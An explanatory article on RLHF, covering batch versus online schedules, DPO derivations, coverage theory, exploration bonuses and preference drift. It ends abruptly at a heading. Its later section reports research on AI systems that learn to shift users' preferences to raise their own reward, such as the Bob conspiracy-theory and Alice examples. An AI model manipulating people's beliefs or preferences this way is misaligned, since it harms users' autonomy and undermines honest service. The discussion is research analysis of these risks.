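# Batch RLHF and continuous co-adaptation between people and AI models

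## How RLHF works, and what "batch", "offline" and "one-directional" mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce responses that people prefer. It is best known for its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict text from a huge body of human writing. They gain a great deal of knowledge this way, but the most probable next words aren't always a helpful answer. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant technique for this purpose.

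The method became famous through InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and compare the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training.

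RLHF usually has three features. Training happens in separate rounds, the comparisons often concern responses from an older version of the model or from a different model, and the mathematics assumes that nothing the model does can change what the people judging it want. Each feature may cause problems, but the remedies differ, and evidence for one remedy is not evidence for another. For example, fresh comparisons might work better than old ones even if continuous updating added nothing, and a model could learn from its users every minute without accounting for how they are changing.

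### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual pipeline begins with people writing good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate those answers. The result is a starting *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Next the policy produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reached that conclusion using video clips of simulated robots, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reached it using text. Comparisons are still noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang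 and colleagues, 2020), hired labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

So the next stage treats a preference as a matter of probability. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

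$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predictions.

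Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a *reward model* $r_\phi$ to score responses in a person's place. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model puts the loser well above the winner. The substitute is serviceable rather than good. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, the reward model for helpfulness sided with the annotators on about 81% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better. Where they saw hardly any difference the figure was 55%, and overall it was 63%.

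$r^*$ does not depend on time, so the formula treats people's scores as the same before, during and after training, whatever the model has shown them in the meantime.

The last stage changes the policy. Reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm known as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), draws responses from the policy, takes the reward model's score for each and shifts the policy towards the high scorers. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

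$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was after imitation. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.99% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied, and to keep them close to the kind that the reward model was trained on.

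This stage doesn't require human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A frozen reward model scores the policy's outputs during training, and the more the policy changes, the less those scores are based on outputs that people have seen.

### Direct preference optimisation

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

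$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

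The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula ignores any such amount. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

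Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $\rho(y)$ is the probability it assigns to a response $y$ divided by the probability the reference policy assigns to the same response.

Training on this loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF and was much simpler to run. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so its scores are also undated.

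DPO is known as an offline method because the original recipe collects the comparisons before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to take comparisons from public datasets, in which case the responses may come from a model the project doesn't have. But the DPO loss can also be used with new comparisons collected between rounds of training. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training with new comparisons in each, where the DPO stage used only the latest batches.

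### When, whose, and whether people change

Writers on RLHF use "online" and "offline" in several senses, and have applied both terms to much the same practice. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far, and called this the offline setting. Two years later, at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did much the same on a roughly weekly cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and called it "iterated online RLHF". They noted that this usage was unconventional, since they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the old one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as two names for one procedure.

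Three questions sort this out.

Types of RLHF differ in when the model updates. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the judgements before optimising the policy. In periodic RLHF, they repeat the cycle of collecting judgements and retraining in separate rounds. "Batch" covers both. Online RLHF, in the strict sense, updates the model in small steps as new judgements of its current responses arrive.

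The responses people judge are on-policy data if they come from the current version of the model in training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that practitioners use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. The looser usage matters because a model starts to drift away from the data it generated as soon as optimisation begins.

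A system is one-directional if it adjusts the model to people but treats the people as unchanging.

How often a model is updated doesn't determine how recent its training data is. A developer could constantly update a model on stale data by feeding it a five-year-old dataset one comparison at a time. Meta did roughly the reverse with Llama 2, collecting comparisons of the newest version's responses and then training in rounds.

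| System | When does the model update? | Whose responses do people judge? | Does the system model people as changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a ready-made dataset (Rafailov and colleagues) | Once, after all the comparisons are in | Those of an earlier or a different model | No |
| *Llama 2* | In rounds, as weekly batches of comparisons arrive | Mainly those of recent versions, plus some public data | No |
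| The 2017 method (Christiano and colleagues) | Throughout, alongside the judging | Those of the current policy | No |

The method of Christiano and colleagues is online by any definition but still one-directional. Three processes ran at the same time: an agent played a video game or moved a simulated robot, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on the comparisons so far and passed its latest scores back to the agent. The researchers assumed that the contractor had a fixed underlying preference and a fixed 10% chance of answering at random. This accounts for occasional mistakes, but not for changes in people as they learn, tire or come to prefer what they keep seeing.

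The opposite combination is also possible. A designer could train in weekly rounds while forecasting how this week's responses will change next week's judgements. *Co-Alignment* (2025) presents a system for joint navigation tasks in which both sides adapt, though it used artificial surrogates instead of humans.

"One-directional" describes what a system assumes, but people change regardless of that assumption. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) adopts the term "criteria drift" for the way users' standards shift as they work with a model's outputs. Fresh comparisons will capture some of that drift, since they record what people think now. But a system that records a change after the fact cannot determine whether it caused the change or whether it should have, so fresher data, though valuable, does not amount to modelling people.

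### Schedules from 2017 to 2026

RLHF began with feedback and training interleaved, contrary to the common claim that it is simply an offline method. Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting every comparison at the start. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to be intertwined with learning "rather than provided statically".

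Ziegler and colleagues applied the interleaved approach to language models. They collected labels throughout a run and retrained the reward model 19 times. This gave their best results on summaries, but it was very difficult to operate. A bug in any one part stopped the whole process, and the team often had to switch to offline training to debug. By the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's judgements might already have been used to train the reward model. Quality control slipped so badly that they didn't notice labellers were rewarding summaries that merely copied whole sentences. The labellers probably did this because copying is quick to check.

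The same team had another mishap that is relevant to unattended training on any schedule. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward during an overnight run, and by morning the model was answering every prompt with sexually explicit text.

They recommended collecting data in batches, as the "right middle ground" between offline and online collection, for reasons of engineering and quality control. Nobody had found that old comparisons were as good as new ones for difficult tasks, and they always planned to collect another batch from the improved policy.

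Laboratories followed that plan to different degrees. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and retraining could repeat continuously, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only been through the imitation stage, so its training was close to offline. Bai and colleagues went further. Their reward models became unreliable at high scores, which they blamed on a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. A better policy would produce such responses, people would compare them, and the next reward model would better distinguish good responses from very good ones. Because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a model's responses, they gave their workers several versions of the model at once to keep the data varied.

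Meta collected new comparisons from annotators every week for Llama 2 and trained five successive RLHF versions. Meta said it gathered new comparisons before each round because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a model whose outputs it wasn't trained on. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each model only on the best responses from the version just before it, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding back top responses from all the earlier versions fixed this. Using only the newest data is therefore risky, even where fresh data are essential. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons to date and restricted only DPO to recent ones.

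The common claim does hold for open-source work. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observed in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source projects were still largely offline, mostly running DPO on comparisons of other models' responses. Much of the reason is that most of these teams can't afford repeated human judging. The paper's own recipe trains in rounds on the current model's responses, but a preference model trained on public data judges them, so the method is on-policy with no person in the loop.

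It is less clear how often teams renewed their data in 2025 and 2026. Lambert, writing in 2026, describes how teams buy comparisons. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with a delivery each week, and a small one costs around $500,000. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and teams expect to throw out much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. These arrangements limit how often teams can train on new comparisons, which favours working in rounds. An earlier version of the book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports a general trend towards more optimisation steps and more algorithms after the initial text-prediction stage, but this does not show how often the data are renewed.

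Lambert also calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, and the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models was unknown. Lambert's evidence that repeated rounds help comes from Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. Chat products now often show users two responses and ask which is better, but some companies train on the answers and others only use them to evaluate models. Periodic training on fresh comparisons is well documented at Anthropic and Meta up to 2024, but Lambert does not establish how much shorter the interval between rounds has become at the leading laboratories since. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports a cycle of about five hours.

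### Bidirectional human-AI alignment

All these schedules concern the model's side of the relationship. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that research has mostly treated alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, as a static, one-way process. They selected 411 papers from an initial pool of 34,213 and reviewed them. The selected papers date from January 2019 to January 2024 and come mainly from machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. The researchers used them to build a framework with two halves.

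Aligning AI to humans, which includes RLHF, covers which values people want in AI systems, how they express them and how developers build them in. The review found that researchers in this area rely heavily on explicit feedback, such as ratings and rankings. It also found that they focus much less on implicit feedback, which is inferred from what users do, such as which options they discard.

Aligning humans to AI covers how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI systems, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response. It forms a loop with aligning AI to humans. Shen and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance changed how people wrote and thought about writing, which created new requirements for the next writing assistants. They want researchers to forecast how human values might develop and to prepare AI systems for it, which demands much more than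 collecting comparisons more often.

The framework sorts papers under two headings and identifies neglected areas, including AI literacy and the effects of AI on society. Sorting papers this way cannot show that a system designed around both headings would serve people better.

The phrase "aligning humans to AI" is also ambiguous. It can mean helping people understand AI systems well enough to use, correct and refuse them, or it can mean getting people to conform to the systems. Shen and colleagues plainly intend the first sense, since they write about human agency and people who can spot and stop risky behaviour. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* also interprets the idea as mutual understanding and adjustment, and its examples include studies of well-calibrated trust. But the categories don't separate the two senses. Training in AI literacy and the auditing of deployed systems sit in the same half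 as "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI" and shifts in public acceptance. That recalibration mostly means adjusting one's trust to a system's track record, which is harmless, but the label would fit less harmless changes in thinking equally well. *Co-Alignment* acknowledges the difficulty. Its method puts a technical bound on adaptation, but it leaves open where the proper limits of AI influence on human thinking lie.

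Two users of a writing assistant can adapt to it in different ways. One learns that it invents quotations and starts checking them. The other sees its stock phrases all day, comes to think that good prose sounds like that, and rates its writing accordingly. The first user is now a better judge of the model and the second may well be a worse one, but RLHF would treat both users' comparisons as equally good evidence of what people want.

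## Theory: what a fixed set of comparisons cannot teach

A comparison of two responses contains no information about a third that the person never saw, and a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. Whether a dataset can train a good policy therefore depends on its *coverage*, which is how well the collected responses include those a good policy would give.

### Three responses and a missing comparison

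Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains many comparisons of A with B, in which people choose A 90% of the time, and no judgments of C. Two candidate policies are P = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.09, 0.01, 0.9).

The DPO loss depends only on $\rho$, the probability a policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. Under P, $\rho(A) = 0.9/0.45 = 2$ and $\rho(B) = 0.1/0.45 \approx 0.222$. Under Q, the values are 0.2 and 0.0222. In both cases $\rho(A)$ is nine times $\rho(B)$, so the two policies have the same loss. With $\beta = 1$, both imply that A beats B 90% of the time, and no policy could fit the data better.

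Yet the policies are very different, as their KL divergences from the reference show:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P) = 0.9\ln 2 + 0.1\ln 0.222 \approx 0.624 - 0.150 = 0.47$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q) = 0.09\ln 0.2 + 0.01\ln 0.0222 + 0.9\ln 9 \approx -0.145 - 0.038 + 1.978 = 1.79$$

(The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.) Any policy that makes A nine times as likely as B has this same loss, whatever probability it gives C. Q gives C nine times out of ten even if C is dangerous advice, and P never gives C even if it is the best response.

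DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss involves only the judged responses. Adding the full penalty would distinguish P from Q. Among all the policies that fit equally well, it would favour one that gives C about 14% of the time, because that policy is closest to the reference, regardless of what people would think of C.

More data from the reference policy would eventually include C. A pair of responses has a 19% chance of containing C, so there is about a 12% chance that none of ten pairs contains it. If C had a probability of one in a million, it would take about 500,000 pairs on average to get one that contains it.

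The example leaves out generalisation. A network that learns to prefer one polite response will probably make other polite responses more likely too. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO raises the probability of the best response even though the dataset doesn't contain it. This works when the responses share suitable features and the data cover those features. Otherwise DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad response.

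### Global and partial coverage

The main result of Song and colleagues is that offline contrastive methods, such as DPO, need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online methods need only partial coverage. Global coverage means that some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

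With A, B and C, the constant is 10, because a policy that always answers C gives C ten times the probability that the reference does. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so its constant is at least that large. Partial coverage applies the same test only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

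Both parts of the result assume Bradley-Terry preferences with a bounded true reward. They also assume that the learned reward has a small mean squared error, $\varepsilon$, on responses drawn from the reference policy. For DPO, the error condition applies to the reward that its policy implies.

The negative result comes from an example with three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. A DPO policy can match the true rewards of the other two almost perfectly and still give the third a small probability. The KL divergence divides that probability by the reference policy's, which is zero, so the divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the regularised objective is minus infinity.

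For the positive half, suppose a policy never gives a response more than $C$ times its reference probability. Errors that are small on the reference policy's responses can then grow only by a limited factor on the new policy's responses, and the policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. DPO needs global coverage to keep $C$ finite. An online method can rely on its reward model, as long as the scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy maximises its score minus the penalty, so it must do at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty:

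$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r] \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy therefore stays in the region where partial coverage is enough. In the example with A, B and C, let $\beta = 1$ and limit the scores to between −1.1 and 1.1, the narrowest range that lets A lead B by the required 2.2. The optimal policy then gives C between 2% and 17% of the time, whatever score the reward model assigns it within that range. That score is still a guess, but a wrong one can do only limited damage. The guarantee is limited too, because policies with a modest KL divergence can still make a rare response vastly more common. Song and colleagues have to assume that the constant for partial coverage is reasonably small.

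"Online" here means only that the policy generates new responses during training. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores these responses, so this is still offline RLHF in the sense defined earlier. The theorem supports training on the current policy's own responses, but it is not evidence for or against collecting new comparisons from people.

Song and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. Controlling the policy on unlabelled responses therefore helps, although in other training experiments coverage alone did not explain the gap between online and offline methods.

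### Asking again, in rounds

The obvious remedy for a missing comparison is to go and get it. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, set out an algorithm for doing so, which repeats five steps:

1. Fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far, including any ready-made dataset.
2. Compute the main policy, which maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty always refers to the original model. If it referred to the previous round's policy, many small moves could add up to a large one.
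3. Choose a second policy, called the enhancer, to supply the other response in each pair. If the ready-made data are diverse, the original model will do. If not, choose a policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in the ways that the reward model is most uncertain about. Its KL divergence from the main policy must be small enough for the expected information to justify it.
4. Draw a batch of prompts, take one response from each policy and have people compare them.
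5. Add the new comparisons to the dataset and start the next round.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever main policy does best on a validation set. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with an uncertainty-seeking enhancer, the method gets close to the best policy without any condition on the initial dataset. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of features that determine the reward, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

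There is no exact formula for a large network's uncertainty, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues interpret two existing practices as rough enhancers: Anthropic used models from different stages of training, and Meta adjusted the randomness of Llama 2's responses.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that can obtain new judgements with learners that can't. In the worst case, a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$, where $C$ measures how poor the coverage is and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. On-policy DPO, which uses a new batch from the latest policy in every round, also needs a number of comparisons that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, but this number isn't multiplied by $C$. Poor coverage instead sets a minimum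 batch size, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$.

The saving grows with each update. Even an uninformative first batch moves the policy somewhat closer to the target. The policy's next responses are then more like the target's, so comparing them reveals more, and the following update is better still. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this process starts if the batch is below the minimum size.

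This result strongly supports collecting fresh data but gives little support for continuous updating, because the learner works in rounds, with a large batch in each. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a set of prompts and responses chosen in advance for their variety. That proof, like the main one, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

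### Deliberate exploration

When responses are sampled from the current policy, people can't judge a response that the policy almost never gives. Researchers call this kind of sampling passive exploration, because new responses come only from the policy's own randomness. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) showed that the number of comparisons passive exploration needs can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

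The usual answer is optimism, which means adding a bonus for uncertainty so that the policy tries responses that might be good. If such a response turns out badly, the comparison reduces the uncertainty and the bonus shrinks. If it turns out well, the policy has found something useful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build the bonus from a record of past comparisons. They represent each pair of responses as a list of $d$ numbers, $\psi$, taken from the model's internal activations, and compute

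$$b_t = w_t\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V_t^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s \le t}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

The matrix $V_t$ accumulates the kinds of difference people have already judged, $\lambda$ is a small starting value, and $w_t$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\lambda = 1$, $w_t$ is constant and $\psi$ has length 1, then 99 comparisons of the same kind cut the bonus to a tenth of its original size.

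Theorists judge such methods by their regret, the total shortfall over all rounds compared with the best policy. Here, a round's shortfall is how much more often the best policy's response would beat a sparring partner's than the current policy's would. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many rounds reduce the bound on it to a tenth. Apart from logarithmic factors, their second bound is no smaller than the first, although they present it as tighter for diverse comparisons. This is because they assume that $\psi$ has a length of at most 1, which limits their measure of diversity to $1/d$, and even that maximum is too low to make the second bound smaller.

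The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains where such factors come from. A new response that is 10 points better than its opponent loses about one comparison in 22,000. One that is 11 points better loses about one in 60,000, and telling the two cases apart takes very many comparisons. Pairing new responses with those of the original model, as *Exploratory Preference Optimization* does, makes such one-sided contests likely. Chen and colleagues instead periodically update the opponent so that the contests stay close. Their bound on the number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of the reward range, which is steep but not exponential.

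Theorists disagree about whether exploration bonuses are necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner without them can have regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The KL penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a fixed factor of the reference policy's probabilities, so the reference policy already gives every response that matters at some minimum rate. But the regret bound includes that factor, which is $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, or about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The result is compatible with the case for exploration, since passive sampling works well when the penalty is strong but may be hopeless when it is weak.

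Some bonuses also fail to work as intended. Li and colleagues prove that a common type has no effect on the policy under the standard KL penalty. This bonus favors reward models that give high scores, but a reward model can raise its scores by adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy.

So far the practical gains from bonuses are modest. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with a reward model in place of people. With plain on-policy DPO, the win rate on new prompts rose from 62.4% after the first round to 72.5% after the third, while their own method reached 74.1%. Most of the improvement came from repeating the rounds. Other designs, such as information-directed exploration, select the pairs expected to be most informative.

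### The case for a fixed dataset

A developer who can't collect more comparisons can subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward instead of adding it. This is called pessimism, and it means that a response scores well only if the data support it. If a reward model gives C a score of 1 with an uncertainty of 3, an optimist treats the score as 4 and a pessimist treats it as −2.

Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy's reward falls below any other policy's by at most twice a measure of the uncertainty about that other policy's reward. The dataset therefore only has to cover one good policy, which is a far weaker requirement than global coverage. One version of the method also guarantees, with high probability, a policy at least as good as a chosen baseline, regardless of coverage. In practice, instead of computing the uncertainty exactly, a developer can train five reward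 models and subtract a penalty that grows with how much their scores differ.

Wu and colleagues find that the KL penalty can make even explicit pessimism unnecessary. Their offline method also only needs data that covers one good policy, though its guarantee again includes a constant that grows as the penalty weakens.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the most favourable result for offline learning. When a reward is learned from comparisons of the reference policy's responses, the expected loss from choosing the response it ranks highest falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This is compatible with the slow improvement of Kim and colleagues' offline learner, because they measure whether the whole distribution of responses is right. Kang measures only whether the top choice is right, which can happen much sooner.

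Kang also assumes that the best response scores clearly higher than every alternative under every reward function the learner considers. This is plausible for a multiple-choice question but less so for an essay, where moving a comma produces another response of almost the same quality. The reference policy must also be able to produce the best response.

A fixed dataset can thus be enough when it already includes good responses and the developer handles the rest cautiously. But if C really is the best response, a pessimistic policy will keep avoiding it, and nobody will discover this without new comparisons.

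### One unchanging set of preferences

All these theorems, offline and online, assume that human preferences do not change. Most of them assume one true reward $r^*$. Wu and colleagues also allow preferences that no single reward could produce, such as liking A over B, B over C and C over A, but the probability of each preference is still fixed. Assuming fixed preferences lets a learner combine comparisons from the first round and the fiftieth as evidence about the same preferences.

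Suppose people compare A with B 1,000 times and choose A 90% of the time. Their tastes then reverse, and they choose B in 90% of the next 1,000 comparisons. A reward model fitted to all 2,000 comparisons estimates A's chance of being chosen at 50%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, although people were never evenly divided. An exploration bonus would make matters worse because $V_t$ only grows, so the bonus for comparing A with B again has shrunk when a new comparison would be most useful.

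Discarding old comparisons would help the model catch up, though the proofs would no longer apply as written. The problem is harder if the model's own responses caused the reversal. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, but the best policy then depends on what the model has shown people. The theorems don't establish whether to use people's earlier preferences or their current ones.

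## Theory: what to optimise when the system changes what people want

If a model's responses change people's preferences, someone has to decide which preferences count before any policy can be called best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. One could defend either obeying or refusing. If the developer had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well, the assistant would soothe her. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

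### A decision process in which rewards change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in a state $s$ (for a chatbot, the conversation so far) and takes an action $a$ (its next response), which leads to a new state with some probability. A fixed reward function scores each step. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*.

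Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, as before. The new element, $\theta$, is the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ now also describes how $\theta$ changes, so an action can change both the conversation and the person's reward function $R_\theta$.

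In practice, $R_\theta$ would be the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person today. If that method can't distinguish having just eaten from no longer liking breakfast, both count as changes in reward. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single "true" reward function underlies all these versions, and see no practical way to find it if it exists.

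A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer must then choose an objective that specifies which of these reward functions scores each step. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state and writing one large reward function doesn't avoid this choice, because the designer must still decide whether to score each step by the person's view before the step, after it or at some other time.

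### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, and two actions. The system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. His rewards are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural view | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

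No policy suits both versions of Bob, because natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even if he stops being one.

One apparently reasonable objective scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it most closely matches a recommender system that maximises clicks as they come in. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100, but each later one scores 100. With a horizon of two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Each further step widens the gap by 90 points, so the optimal policy converts him whenever the horizon is three steps or longer.

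Perhaps Bob is better off converted, if the numbers are right. This defence assumes that the value of a period is the sum of the values of its moments, and that one point for natural Bob is worth the same as one point for converted Bob. Philosophers contest both assumptions, and nothing in ordinary reward learning establishes the second. Bob also cannot protect himself by objecting more strongly. If his initial objection were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, conversion would still give a higher total from the thirteenth step. He would have to increase his objection along with the horizon, and converted Bob could respond by exaggerating in the other direction.

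The numbers don't determine which Bob should count, either. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she is energised. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, yet any objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

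### Freezing the reward model

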